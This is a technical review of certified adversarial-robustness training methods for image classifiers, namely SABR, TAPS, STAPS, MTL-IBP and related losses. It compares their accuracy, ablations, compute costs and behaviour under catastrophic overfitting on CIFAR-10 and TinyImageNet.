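SABR's large gain at 2/255 is relative to IBP. COLT and IBP-R had already come within about one point of SABR's natural accuracy, and IBP-R within one point of its certified accuracy. At 8/255, COLT and IBP-R each certified less than 29% of images. Müller and colleagues' own branch-and-bound verifier certified 35.30% of images for the IBP network, so SABR's advantage over IBP at this radius is all in natural accuracy. SABR's main achievement was therefore to do well at both radii. SortNet, an architecture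 that limits how fast the outputs can change, remained ahead at 8/255, with 54.84% natural and 40.39% certified accuracy.

Müller and colleagues then changed one component at a time, at 2/255 with λ = 0.05, and tested on 1,000 images:

| Variant | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SABR | 80.4 | 61.0 |
| Single-step attack | 80.8 | 58.2 |
| Box around the clean image | 82.5 | 27.4 |
| Box at a random position | 84.1 | 28.3 |
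| No projection, so the box may stick out | 80.0 | 61.9 |
| CROWN-IBP bounds instead of intervals | 80.3 | 56.7 |

Without any attack, certified accuracy falls by more than half. A weak attack recovers most of that loss. The single-step version takes 3T instead of 10T and loses 2.8 points. It starts from the clean image but does not collapse, unlike the FGSM training of Wong and colleagues at 8/255. The tighter CROWN-IBP bounds make the result worse, in line with the paradox of tight relaxations. Dropping the projection gains 0.9 points, which is nine images and could easily be noise.

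### Why small boxes work

According to Müller and colleagues, the attack finds roughly where the worst allowed input lies, and the box covers nearby inputs that the attack missed. The loss then closely approximates the worst-case loss, without the error that builds up when intervals cover the whole region. The poor results for random boxes and boxes centred on the clean input seem to support this explanation.

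De Palma and colleagues found a case that fits badly with the idea that SABR works because its box contains the worst input. For a target of 2/255, they ran the whole SABR procedure, attack and box, at a radius of 4.2/255 with λ = 0.01. Where the attack reaches the edge of this larger region, the box covers only changes between about 4.12/255 and 4.2/255, more than twice what the verifier allows, so it contains no permitted input. The network nevertheless reached 79.69% natural and 63.33% certified accuracy, both slightly better than the original. De Palma and colleagues conclude that SABR performs well because the loss can be tuned anywhere between the attack and the bound, and that including the worst input in the box may matter little. Mao and colleagues' tuned configuration supports this, since they trained at 3/255 for the 2/255 target and their boxes can also lie wholly outside the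 permitted region.

De Palma and colleagues also tested whether approximating the worst-case loss more closely gives a better network. They estimated that loss on 100 held-out images with 15 seconds of branch and bound per margin, then compared the λ whose loss was closest to the estimate with the λ that gave the lowest sum of ordinary and estimated worst-case loss. At 2/255, the closest match was λ = 0.003, which gave 81.48% natural and 60.01% certified accuracy, while the λ with the lowest sum, 0.01, gave 79.69% and 63.33%. At 8/255, the closest match was λ = 0.7, with 51.95% and 35.01%, while the λ with the lowest sum, 0.4, gave 57.23% and 33.47%. The 8/255 result is weaker evidence against choosing the closest match, which has higher certified accuracy there and is worse only if natural accuracy counts equally.

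The ablation on box position can't distinguish between the two accounts, since both predict its result. A box around the clean image takes the attack out of the loss, so shrinking the box leads back to ordinary training instead of adversarial training. The 4.2/255 result does rule out the claim that the box must contain the worst permitted input. It is still possible that the box lies near the worst input of a larger region, and that a network that classifies that input correctly has margin to spare in the smaller region. This looser version of the original explanation is also the reasoning behind the enlarged attack in IBP-R.

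## TAPS and STAPS: bounds for the first layers, attacks for the last

SABR begins with a small box, but interval errors still build up as the box passes through every layer. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS (training via adversarial propagation through subnetworks), which uses intervals for only the first layers and an attack for the rest. Like COLT, TAPS attacks neuron values inside the network, but it trains all layers at once. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the full allowed region.

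### One training step

TAPS splits the network at a fixed layer into a first and a second part. A step then runs as follows:

1. IBP propagates the full box of radius ε through the first part and gives a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ for every neuron at the split.
2. For each wrong class, PGD searches this box for the neuron values that make the second part's margin against that class as small as possible.
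3. Cross-entropy on the margins found gives the TAPS loss.
4. The gradient of the loss flows back through the second part, crosses the split and continues through the bounds into the first part.

As in COLT, spurious points in the attacked region raise the loss, while any failure of PGD to find the worst point lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel. The TAPS loss cannot exceed the IBP loss, but it may be higher or lower than the worst-case loss.

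A small example shows why the position of the split matters. Suppose a neuron computes z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), for which IBP gives the exact range [0, 2]. Two neurons in the next layer both compute ReLU(z − 1), and the output is their difference, which is always 0. IBP bounds each neuron by [0, 1] and the output by [−1, 1]. If the split comes right after z, PGD searches [0, 2] and finds 0 everywhere. If the split comes after the two neurons, PGD searches the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], finds the point (0, 1), which the two neurons can never produce, and returns −1, the same lower bound as IBP. In general, interval bounds are exact for a single linear layer applied to a box, so TAPS gains nothing over IBP unless the second part contains at least one ReLU layer.

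### The gradient connector

To train the first part, TAPS needs to know how the attacked point zᵢ moves when the bounds lᵢ and uᵢ move. The point is the outcome of a search, so it has no well-defined gradient with respect to the bounds. COLT's frozen early layers avoid the problem, but they never learn to keep the region around their outputs small. TAPS instead assigns a substitute gradient, the gradient connector:

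∂zᵢ/∂lᵢ = max(0, 1 − (zᵢ − lᵢ) / (c · (uᵢ − lᵢ)))

∂zᵢ/∂uᵢ = max(0, 1 − (uᵢ − zᵢ) / (c · (uᵢ − lᵢ)))

The constant c lies between 0 and 1 and defaults to 0.5. With this default and neuron bounds of [0, 2], a point at 0 passes its whole gradient to the lower bound, a point at 0.5 passes half of it, and a point at 1 passes none to either bound. If a larger zᵢ would reduce the loss, the update raises the lower bound, which narrows the box on the side where the attack increased the loss.

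The formula treats each neuron separately. This is exact for a single attack step, apart from the choice of starting point, because one neuron's bounds do not affect another's step or clipping. It is an approximation for several steps.

With c = 0, only a point exactly on a bound passes gradient. Attacked points often stop short of the bounds, so many neurons would receive no gradient, and an arbitrarily small widening of the interval could switch the gradient from 1 to 0. With c = 1, a point close to the lower bound still passes some gradient to the upper one. Mao and colleagues tested different values and found that c = 0 gave poor natural accuracy and that the share of images on which the network withstood all the internal attacks peaked at c = 0.5.

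### A separate attack for every class

Ordinary PGD looks for the single point with the highest cross-entropy, and the network may classify that point correctly even when it misclassifies others in the box. Suppose there are two wrong classes and the attack can reach three points, with margins (0.1, 0.1), (−0.2, 3) and (3, −0.2). The first point has a cross-entropy of log(1 + 2e^−0.1), or about 1.03, and the other two have about 0.82 each. A perfect attack on the cross-entropy picks the first point, so training never uses the two misclassified points.

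TAPS runs one attack per class, each minimizing one margin. In the example, both attacks find a margin of −0.2, and the cross-entropy on these two values is 1.24. No single point has both margins at −0.2, so the TAPS loss, like the IBP loss, overestimates the worst-case loss. The benefit of separate attacks is that a negative margin reliably indicates that the box contains a misclassified point.

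Separate attacks improve certified accuracy only slightly over a single attack. On MNIST with a radius of 0.3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they raised it from 92.91% to 93.03% with three ReLU layers in the second part, and from 92.41% to 92.70% with six. With one ReLU layer, the default, training with a single attack collapsed repeatedly and natural accuracy ended at 31.47%, so separate attacks matter mainly for stability.

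### Multiplying by the IBP loss

A low TAPS loss does not make a network easy to verify, so Mao and colleagues multiply it by the ordinary IBP loss:

loss = TAPS loss × IBP loss

The product of the TAPS loss and the IBP loss is small if either loss is small. Mao and colleagues reason that interval bounds should suffice for easy images, while the TAPS bounds handle harder ones. In practice, they average each loss over the batch before multiplying, which makes the gradients less noisy, but the product then no longer weighs the two losses image by image. By the product rule, the gradient has one term that lowers the TAPS loss and one that lowers the IBP loss. By default, they give the TAPS term five times the weight of the IBP term.

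MNIST experiments at radius 0.3 show how much TAPS relies on the IBP factor. IBP training alone gave 93.15% certified accuracy, and TAPS at its default weight of 5 raised this to 93.62%. Certified accuracy fell to 82.67% at a weight of 20 and to 17.50% with the TAPS loss alone, although the network trained with that loss alone withstood attack on 94.50% of the images. Average verification time per image rose from 6.9 seconds at the default weight to 817 seconds without the IBP factor. The results for the weight of 20 and for the TAPS loss alone cover only part of the test set, because verification hit a two-day limit.

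### STAPS

Boxes grow with depth whatever their initial size, so SABR constrains either the early layers too little or the late layers too much. TAPS relaxes the constraint only in the late layers. STAPS combines SABR and TAPS to spread the relaxation more evenly. It attacks the pixels to find SABR's small box, propagates that box through the first part of the network, and attacks the second part once per class. It also replaces the IBP loss in the product with SABR's loss.

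### How close the loss comes to the worst case

Mao and colleagues compared the losses with exact worst-case values on MNIST, using a three-layer network small enough for an integer-programming solver. SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's. TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error and the smallest variance, so its low mean error was not just the result of large errors in opposite directions averaging out across images. This supports the claim that the two kinds of error offset each other for individual images, at least in a small network. The comparison does not show that the closer approximation is what improves accuracy, and De Palma and colleagues dispute that it is.

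### What the step costs

Let t be the cost of an ordinary training step through the first part, so that the second part accounts for T − t. IBP through the first part costs 2t. Each attack on the second part needs M steps plus one final pass for the loss and the weight update, which comes to (M + 1)(T − t). With K classes, the total for TAPS is

2t + K(M + 1)(T − t)

STAPS adds the attack on the pixels. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues count this as a full PGD training step:

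2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) + (M + 1)T

The extra attack would add only MT if counted as in SABR. The formulas also omit the interval pass through the second part, which the IBP factor needs and which would add at most 2(T − t). However, only the K − 1 wrong classes strictly need an attack, which lowers the total. None of these corrections changes the estimates much.

The following figures use M = 8, the default in CTRAIN, an open-source library for certified training. SABR with the same attack takes 10T for any number of classes.

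| Classes | Second part's share of a step | TAPS | STAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.8T | 19.8T |
| 10 | 90% | 81.2T | 90.2T |
| 200 | 10% | 181.8T | 190.8T |
| 200 | 90% | 1,620.2T | 1,629.2T |

TAPS takes about as much compute as SABR when there are ten classes and the second part is small. It takes too much compute to be practical when there are many classes and the second part is large, because the two factors multiply.

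In CNN7, the last layers happen to need little compute. Counting multiplications, and assuming that each ReLU layer moves together with the layer that feeds it, a second part with one ReLU layer takes up 11% of a pass on CIFAR-10 and 4% on TinyImageNet. With five ReLU layers, the share on CIFAR-10 is 99%. The tuned settings in CTBENCH then give these nominal costs:

- At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, TAPS uses five ReLU layers and M = 24, for 247T. STAPS uses one ReLU layer and comes to 55T.
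- At 8/255, both use one ReLU layer and M = 30, which gives 36T for TAPS and 67T for STAPS.
- On TinyImageNet, both use one ReLU layer and a single-step attack with three restarts, so M = 3. TAPS costs 33T and STAPS 37T, despite the 200 classes.

Training times in the 2023 paper are consistent with the count. On TinyImageNet, moving one more ReLU layer into the second part raises that part's share from 3.8% to 12.4% and the nominal compute of TAPS from 33T to 101T, a factor of 3.1 that barely depends on M. The measured time also rose by a factor of 3.1, from 306,036 to 944,520 seconds.

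The compute formula applies only once the radius has stopped rising. Until then, TAPS trains with the IBP loss alone, which takes 2T per step. This phase lasts 80 of 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, which nearly halves the average compute per step, but only 20 of 80 on TinyImageNet.

A weaker attack would save more compute. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a single step without restarts gave 93.36% certified accuracy, compared with 93.62% for 20 steps, and 100 steps did no better. If a single step also worked nearly as well on CIFAR-10, TAPS with one ReLU layer in the second part would need only 4T.

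### Accuracy and training time in the original experiments

Mao and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network on one RTX 3090 and each TinyImageNet network on one Titan RTX. Accuracies are in percent.

| Setting | Method | ReLU layers in second part | Natural | Certified | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TAPS | 5 | 75.09 | 61.56 | 141,281 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | STAPS | 1 | 79.76 | 62.98 | 47,631 |
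| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TAPS | 1 | 49.76 | 35.10 | 27,017 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | STAPS | 1 | 52.82 | 34.65 | 48,706 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | TAPS | 1 | 28.34 | 20.82 | 306,036 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | STAPS | 2 | 28.98 | 22.16 | 861,639 |

STAPS trained three times as fast as TAPS at 2/255, despite its additional attack, because its second part is much smaller. At 8/255, where the second parts are the same size, the additional attack made STAPS slower than TAPS. TAPS took 141,000 seconds at 2/255, a time that De Palma and colleagues mistakenly list for STAPS.

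TAPS beat IBP's published results in all three settings. It did poorly against SABR on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, its natural accuracy was 4.2 points lower and its certified accuracy 1.3 points lower, and it used far more compute per step. STAPS was ahead of SABR at 2/255, but by only 0.14 points in certified accuracy. This is well within the noise, since STAPS averaged 62.72% over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.23. At 8/255, STAPS was 0.4 points higher than SABR in natural accuracy and 0.5 points lower in certified accuracy.

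The clearest gain was on TinyImageNet, where STAPS exceeded SABR's certified accuracy by 1.7 points with almost the same natural accuracy. STAPS took ten days on one graphics card. Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline, because De Palma and colleagues later got much better results from SABR on this dataset by retuning it. Kaulen and colleagues did not include TAPS or STAPS in their 2026 comparison, so the effect of wider tuning on either method is unknown.

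### Where to split the network

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with TAPS at every possible split to test the effect of enlarging the second part. The table lists the resulting CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, and the nominal compute per step with M = 8. With no ReLU layer in the second part, TAPS reduces to IBP.

| ReLU layers in second part | Nominal cost | 2/255: natural | 2/255: certified | 8/255: natural | 8/255: certified |
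|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (IBP) | 2T | 67.27 | 56.14 | 48.15 | 34.60 |
| 1 | 12T | 70.10 | 57.48 | 49.76 | 35.10 |
| 2 | 34T | 70.74 | 57.39 | 47.28 | 33.12 |
| 3 | 56T | 71.88 | 58.23 | 48.76 | 33.12 |
| 4 | 67T | 72.45 | 59.47 | 50.19 | 34.35 |
| 5 | 89T | 75.09 | 61.56 | 50.20 | 33.72 |
| 6 | 90T | 75.40 | 61.11 | 51.03 | 34.44 |

At 2/255, enlarging the second part improves accuracy over almost the whole range. Going from one ReLU layer to five takes more than seven times as much compute and adds about five points of natural and four points of certified accuracy. The gain in certified accuracy depends on verifying with branch and bound. With plain intervals as the verifier, certified accuracy falls from 53.54% for IBP training to 24.36% with five ReLU layers.

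At 8/255, certified accuracy peaks with one ReLU layer in the second part of the network, so the extra compute for a larger second part is wasted. Mao and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem, and a further test supports them. They attacked each trained network at every split, not just the one used to train it. The network trained with one ReLU layer in its second part did best at every split, including those used to train the others, so training with a larger second part had failed to optimise even its own objective well.

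On TinyImageNet, using two ReLU layers instead of one in the second part of the network tripled training time for TAPS. Certified accuracy rose from 20.82% to 20.84%, which is two more test images, and natural accuracy fell by 1.3 points. For STAPS, the second ReLU layer raised certified accuracy from 22.04% to 22.16% and training time from four days to ten. STAPS kept nearly all of its advantage over SABR with only one ReLU layer in that part.

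## MTL-IBP and related losses: weighting an attack against a bound

SABR runs an attack and then computes interval bounds from the result, while TAPS uses the opposite order. In *Expressive Losses*, De Palma and colleagues run the attack and compute the bounds separately on the same image, then combine the results with a single weight. This makes it easy to strengthen, weaken or remove the attack and measure how much certified accuracy it adds and how much training time it takes.

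### Three ways to blend

Let A be the attack loss, which is the cross-entropy on the attacked image, and let B be the bound loss that IBP gives for the full allowed region. The over-approximation coefficient α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the bound. It stays fixed throughout training. MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) · A + α · B

The name refers to multi-task learning, with resistance to attacks as one task and ease of verification as the other.

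CC-IBP, short for convex combinations, averages the network's outputs before it computes a loss. For each wrong class i, it mixes the margin on the attacked image with the IBP lower bound on that margin, and then takes the cross-entropy of the mixed margins:

mixed mᵢ = (1 − α) · mᵢ on the attacked image + α · lower bound on mᵢ

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which puts the weights in the exponents:

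Exp-IBP loss = A^(1−α) · B^α

As an invented example, suppose there is only one wrong class. The margin on the attacked image is 1, and the IBP lower bound is a very loose −50. Then A is log(1 + e^−1), or about 0.31, and B is about 50. With α = 0.01 the three losses are:

- MTL-IBP: 0.99 · 0.31 + 0.01 · 50 = 0.81
- CC-IBP: the mixed margin is 0.99 · 1 − 0.01 · 50 = 0.49, which gives a loss of 0.48
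- Exp-IBP: 0.31^0.99 · 50^0.01 = 0.33

At α = 0.01, the bound supplies more than half of the MTL-IBP loss but barely changes the Exp-IBP loss, which would need α = 0.19 to reach 0.81. De Palma and colleagues prove that for the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the CC-IBP or Exp-IBP loss. This fits the α values they chose for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which were 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP.

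MTL-IBP and CC-IBP also differ on images that the network classifies by a large margin even under attack. If the margin on the attacked image were 10 instead of 1, CC-IBP's mixed margin would be 9.4 and its loss almost zero. The MTL-IBP loss would still be 0.5, all of it from the bound. MTL-IBP therefore keeps tightening the bounds on these images, while CC-IBP does little to tighten them.

### Expressive losses

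De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it meets three conditions:

- For every α, the loss lies between the attack loss and the bound loss.
- The loss rises continuously as α rises.
- The loss equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the bound loss at α = 1.

SABR meets these conditions with λ as α. Its loss equals the attack loss at λ = 0 and the IBP loss at λ = 1. Increasing λ produces a box that contains the previous one, so the interval bounds never tighten and the loss never decreases. The loss is continuous in λ because clipping, linear layers and ReLUs are all continuous.

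The set-ups for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 differ slightly from the definition. For the three new losses, De Palma and colleagues run the attack at a radius of 4.2/255, as in IBP-R, but compute the bounds for 2/255. An attacked image can then lie outside the region the bounds cover, so A is no longer guaranteed to be lower than B. In practice it almost always will be, because the interval bounds of these networks are extremely loose. The original SABR multiplies its ReLU intervals by 0.8 at this radius, so its loss at λ = 1 is lower than the IBP loss.

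De Palma and colleagues' hypothesis is that expressivity is the key to good results and that the particular formula matters much less. An expressive loss can reach any compromise between attack and bound through one setting, so it can suit both small radii, where branch and bound copes with loose networks, and large radii, where it needs more help. Their original results, in percent, are:

| Setting | Loss | α | Natural | Certified |
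|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.004 | 80.11 | 63.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 80.09 | 63.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Exp-IBP | 0.095 | 80.61 | 61.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.5 | 53.35 | 35.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.71 | 35.27 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Exp-IBP | 0.5 | 53.97 | 35.04 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.01 | 37.56 | 26.09 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 38.61 | 26.39 |
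| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Exp-IBP | 0.04 | 38.71 | 26.18 |

On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP beats SABR's published results at both radii, by about one point of natural accuracy and less than half a point of certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, it beats STAPS, the previous best, by 8.6 points of natural and 3.9 points of certified accuracy. Linear bounds without branch and bound certify 23.65% of TinyImageNet images for the MTL-IBP network, more than the 22.16% that STAPS reached with a complete verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy depends heavily on the verifier, since linear bounds certify 51.35% of images and plain intervals certify none.

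The large gain on TinyImageNet comes from tuning rather than from the new formulas. De Palma and colleagues retuned SABR with a weight penalty 50 times stronger than the original, and it reached 38.68% natural and 25.85% certified accuracy there, close to the three new losses. This is good evidence that the formula matters little. They tuned on the evaluation images, a common practice, so all these figures are probably slightly too high. Mao and colleagues later gave the bound more weight in MTL-IBP and certified 64.41% of images at 2/255 and 27.73% on TinyImageNet, with natural accuracy more than one point lower in each case.

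It is harder to judge whether expressivity is necessary, because De Palma and colleagues did not retune the non-expressive hybrids in the same way. IBP-R offers some indirect evidence, since no setting of its penalty makes its loss equal to the IBP loss. At 2/255, on a network twice as wide, it has reached 80.46% natural and 62.03% certified accuracy, close to MTL-IBP's results. At 8/255, its best certified accuracy is eight points lower than MTL-IBP's. This pattern is consistent with large radii requiring a loss near the IBP end of the range, although the 8/255 result comes from a smaller network.

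Fan and Li had already tried an equally weighted sum of the two losses as a baseline for AdvIBP. They trained the network layer by layer, as in COLT, and could certify 26.22% of images at 8/255 using plain intervals. MTL-IBP with equal weights reaches about 34.6% by the same measure. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference to the baseline's layer-by-layer training and to their own use of the initialization and penalty terms from Shi and colleagues.

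### Testing whether a closer approximation helps

The comparison of λ values for SABR was part of a larger experiment in which De Palma and colleagues tested whether a training loss closer to the worst-case loss gives a better network. They held out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained CNN7 on the rest, using five values of α for each loss at each radius, from 0.001 to 0.03 at 2/255 and from 0.3 to 0.7 at 8/255.

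They chose α by the same two rules as for SABR: the closest match to the branch-and-bound estimate of the worst-case loss, or the lowest sum of ordinary loss and estimated worst-case loss. They then retrained with each chosen value on the full training set. The test accuracies for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, in percent, are:

| Radius | Loss | Rule | α | Natural | Certified | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
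| 2/255 | CC-IBP | Closest match | 0.003 | 81.93 | 61.12 | 143.05 |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | Lowest sum | 0.01 | 79.95 | 63.70 | 143.65 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | Closest match | 0.003 | 79.86 | 62.43 | 142.29 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | Lowest sum | 0.007 | 79.26 | 63.33 | 142.59 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | Closest match | 0.7 | 51.45 | 35.29 | 86.74 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | Lowest sum | 0.5 | 53.62 | 35.11 | 88.73 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | Both | 0.3 | 57.15 | 33.84 | 90.99 |

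The closest match never gave a higher sum of accuracies than the lowest-sum rule, and at 2/255 it also gave lower certified accuracy. The better networks had training losses above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255, so neither overestimating nor underestimating is always better.

The 2/255 result is stronger evidence. Branch and bound that stops after 15 seconds returns an upper limit on the worst-case loss, so a training loss above this estimate is even further above the true value. A training loss below the estimate, as at 8/255, could still be close to the true value. Even the 2/255 result is not conclusive, because the estimate may be looser for some networks than for others, and the differences in the sum at that radius are only 0.6 and 0.3 points. The experiment therefore gives no sign that a close match helps, but it does not establish that a close match does harm. For TAPS,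 the accuracy of the approximation is thus not in itself a reason to run the additional attacks.

### The compute for one step

The training algorithm for MTL-IBP includes an attack, at MT, and interval propagation, at 2T, just as SABR's does. The network also classifies the finished attacked image to give A, and the gradient of A flows back to the weights, which costs another T. Blending the two losses takes almost no time, so the total is

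M · T + T + 2T = (M + 3)T

CTBENCH, by Mao and colleagues, lists (M + 2)T for MTL-IBP and describes it as IBP plus PGD, but its own entries for those two parts, 2T and (M + 1)T, add up to (M + 3)T. The lower figure is correct for SABR, which has no separate loss on the attacked image. MTL-IBP needs a separate pass to compute that loss, because the last attack step evaluates the network on the image before the final move and IBP centres its intervals on the clean image. De Palma and colleagues also take the batch normalisation statistics for the interval bounds from this pass.

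The missing T makes little difference with a strong attack. With eight steps the total is 11T instead of 10T, but with a single step it is 4T instead of 3T, an increase of a third. CC-IBP and Exp-IBP need the same passes as MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet, De Palma and colleagues measured 46,000 seconds for CC-IBP, 45,700 for MTL-IBP and 45,900 for Exp-IBP on identical hardware.

### How strong the attack needs to be

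De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with no attack, a single-step attack and eight-step PGD to find out what the attack contributes. Without an attack, A is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The single-step attack starts from a random point and takes a step long enough that clipping always leaves the image at a corner of the region. Accuracies are in percent.

| Radius | Loss | Attack | Natural | Certified | Training time (s) |
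|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | None | 81.22 | 36.09 | 9,330 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | Single step | 79.70 | 62.67 | 10,800 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | Eight steps | 80.11 | 63.24 | 17,600 |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | None | 82.12 | 38.80 | 9,400 |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | Single step | 80.22 | 62.94 | 10,800 |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | Eight steps | 80.09 | 63.78 | 17,700 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | None | 55.62 | 33.62 | 14,400 |
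| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | Single step | 53.35 | 35.44 | 17,000 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | Eight steps | 53.30 | 35.19 | 28,300 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | None | 57.95 | 33.21 | 14,800 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | Single step | 53.71 | 35.27 | 17,200 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | Eight steps | 53.12 | 35.17 | 28,200 |

For MTL-IBP, the change in certified accuracy per unit of additional training time works out as follows:

| Radius | Change of attack | Certified accuracy (points) | Additional time (s) | Points per 1,000 s |
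|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | None to single step | +26.58 | 1,470 | +18.1 |
| 2/255 | Single step to eight steps | +0.57 | 6,800 | +0.08 |
| 8/255 | None to single step | +1.82 | 2,600 | +0.70 |
| 8/255 | Single step to eight steps | −0.25 | 11,300 | −0.02 |

At 2/255, reducing the attack from eight steps to one shortens training from 4.9 hours to 3 hours and leaves 57 fewer of 10,000 images certified. Per second of training time, the single step adds over 200 times as much certified accuracy as the other seven. At 8/255, the additional steps bring no benefit.

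Even the gain of 0.57 points is uncertain, since Mao and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.37 points in certified accuracy across three random seeds for MTL-IBP at 2/255. But CC-IBP gains 0.84 points from the stronger attack, which makes a small real benefit more likely. The loss of 0.25 points at 8/255 could easily be noise, since four CC-IBP runs at that radius ranged from 34.73% to 35.34%. Mao and colleagues also found that more attack steps lowered MTL-IBP's certified accuracy in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so they used a single step in the others.

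Comparing MTL-IBP with pure IBP, which amounts to α = 1, gives a fairer estimate of what the attack adds at 2/255 than the gain of 26.58 points does. For the runs without an attack, De Palma and colleagues raised α to make the networks easier to verify, at 2/255 from 0.004 to 0.01 for MTL-IBP and from 0.01 to 0.05 for CC-IBP. With the original α, certified accuracy would probably have been even lower. But an α of 0.01 is still far from the best choice for certified accuracy without an attack, because pure IBP certifies about 56% of images, although its natural accuracy is only about 67%. MTL-IBP with a single-step attack gains roughly 12 points of natural and 7 points of certified accuracy over pure IBP.

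At 8/255 the attack mostly trades natural accuracy for certified accuracy, lowering MTL-IBP's natural accuracy by 2.3 points and raising its certified accuracy by 1.8. This is probably because α is larger than at 2/255. With equal weights on the two losses, the bound already provides much of the training signal for robustness. At 2/255 the weight on the bound is tiny, so without an attack the network trains on something close to the ordinary loss.

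The measured times rise more slowly than the count of passes. The count is 3T without an attack, 4T with one step and 11T with eight, so eight-step training should take 3.7 times as long as training without an attack. At 2/255 it took 1.9 times as long. Each of the eight steps added about 1,030 seconds, a ninth of the time for the run without an attack, rather than the third expected from the count. As in PGD training, attack passes are faster than ordinary ones. The run without an attack also includes work that isn't in the count, such as loading data and computing Shi and colleagues' penalty terms during the ramp-up.

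### Catastrophic overfitting

The success of the single-step attack is surprising, because ordinary adversarial training with such an attack can fail abruptly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network's accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly drops to about zero, while its accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or even jumps. A single step works only if the gradient at the starting point accurately predicts the loss at the far side of the region. Once the loss surface becomes strongly curved, the step lands on harmless images, and training on them no longer teaches the network to resist harmful ones. Wong and colleagues saw such collapses, to 0.00%, at 8/255. One of them occurred with a step of twice the radius, whereas De Palma and colleagues use a step of ten times the radius.

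None of the published MTL-IBP, CC-IBP or Exp-IBP networks can have collapsed, because certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack. That left open whether the bounds had prevented a collapse or whether none would have happened anyway. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, trained CNN7 in the same settings with the single-step attack alone, which corresponds to α = 0. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks:

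| Setting | Single-step attack alone (%) | Best network with a blended loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 74.46 | 69.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.00 | 36.50 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.92 | 28.46 |

The bounds prevented a collapse at 8/255. In the other two settings, training with the attack alone did not collapse and gave slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack. The bounds may help because tight interval bounds leave few ReLUs that can switch state within the perturbation region. This makes the network close to linear there, so a single gradient step better approximates the worst-case perturbation. Mao and colleagues estimated that between 1.5% and 3.4% of neurons could switch in an MTL-IBP network trained for 2/255.

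De Palma, Durand and colleagues then moved away from the usual certified training set-up and trained an 18-layer residual network, PreActResNet18, for only 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. They used FGSM without a random start, the version most prone to collapse. With the attack alone, accuracy under PGD fell to nearly zero about halfway through training at 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. Exp-IBP and MTL-IBP each prevented this at both radii. With a noisier single-step attack, N-FGSM, Exp-IBP reached 13.67% accuracy under AutoAttack at 24/255. Five-step PGD training reached 12.39% and took slightly longer per epoch, while ten-step PGD training reached 15.83%.

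This protection can severely lower natural accuracy. After 160 epochs of training at 24/255, CNN7 had 23.03% natural accuracy with Exp-IBP and 49.31% with five-step PGD. In the same set-up on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Exp-IBP reached 3.25% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 5.52% for five-step PGD. In one case, with PreActResNet18 trained on photographs of house numbers at 12/255, MTL-IBP also caused a collapse that N-FGSM alone had avoided.

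MTL-IBP has difficulty with deep networks because interval bounds widen quickly with depth. Before training, the average IBP loss at 24/255 was about 9 × 10^5 for CNN7 and 2 × 10^16 for PreActResNet18. In a weighted average, a loss that large far outweighs the attack loss unless α is tiny. The tuned α for MTL-IBP was 10^−8 on CIFAR-10 and less than 10^−14 on the house numbers. Exp-IBP used α = 0.02 on CIFAR-10, and raising 2 × 10^16 to the power 0.02 gives only about 2. The choice of formula therefore matters on deep networks, though it hardly matters on CNN7, where the starting weights and the slow ramp-up keep the bounds moderate.

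Preventing a collapse does not even require full interval bounds. The same study introduces ForwAbs, which adds a penalty on the width of the output intervals to the attack loss and computes that width as if no ReLU ever narrowed an interval:

width after layer k = |Wₖ| · width after layer k − 1

The calculation starts from a width of 2ε for every pixel value and takes one forward pass, while IBP takes two. For CNN7 at 24/255, with the 160-epoch schedule, ForwAbs raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 14.39%, from 0.23% with N-FGSM alone, and added very little time per epoch. Plain intervals certified only 0.46% of images for the ForwAbs-trained network, compared with 16.56% after pure IBP training.

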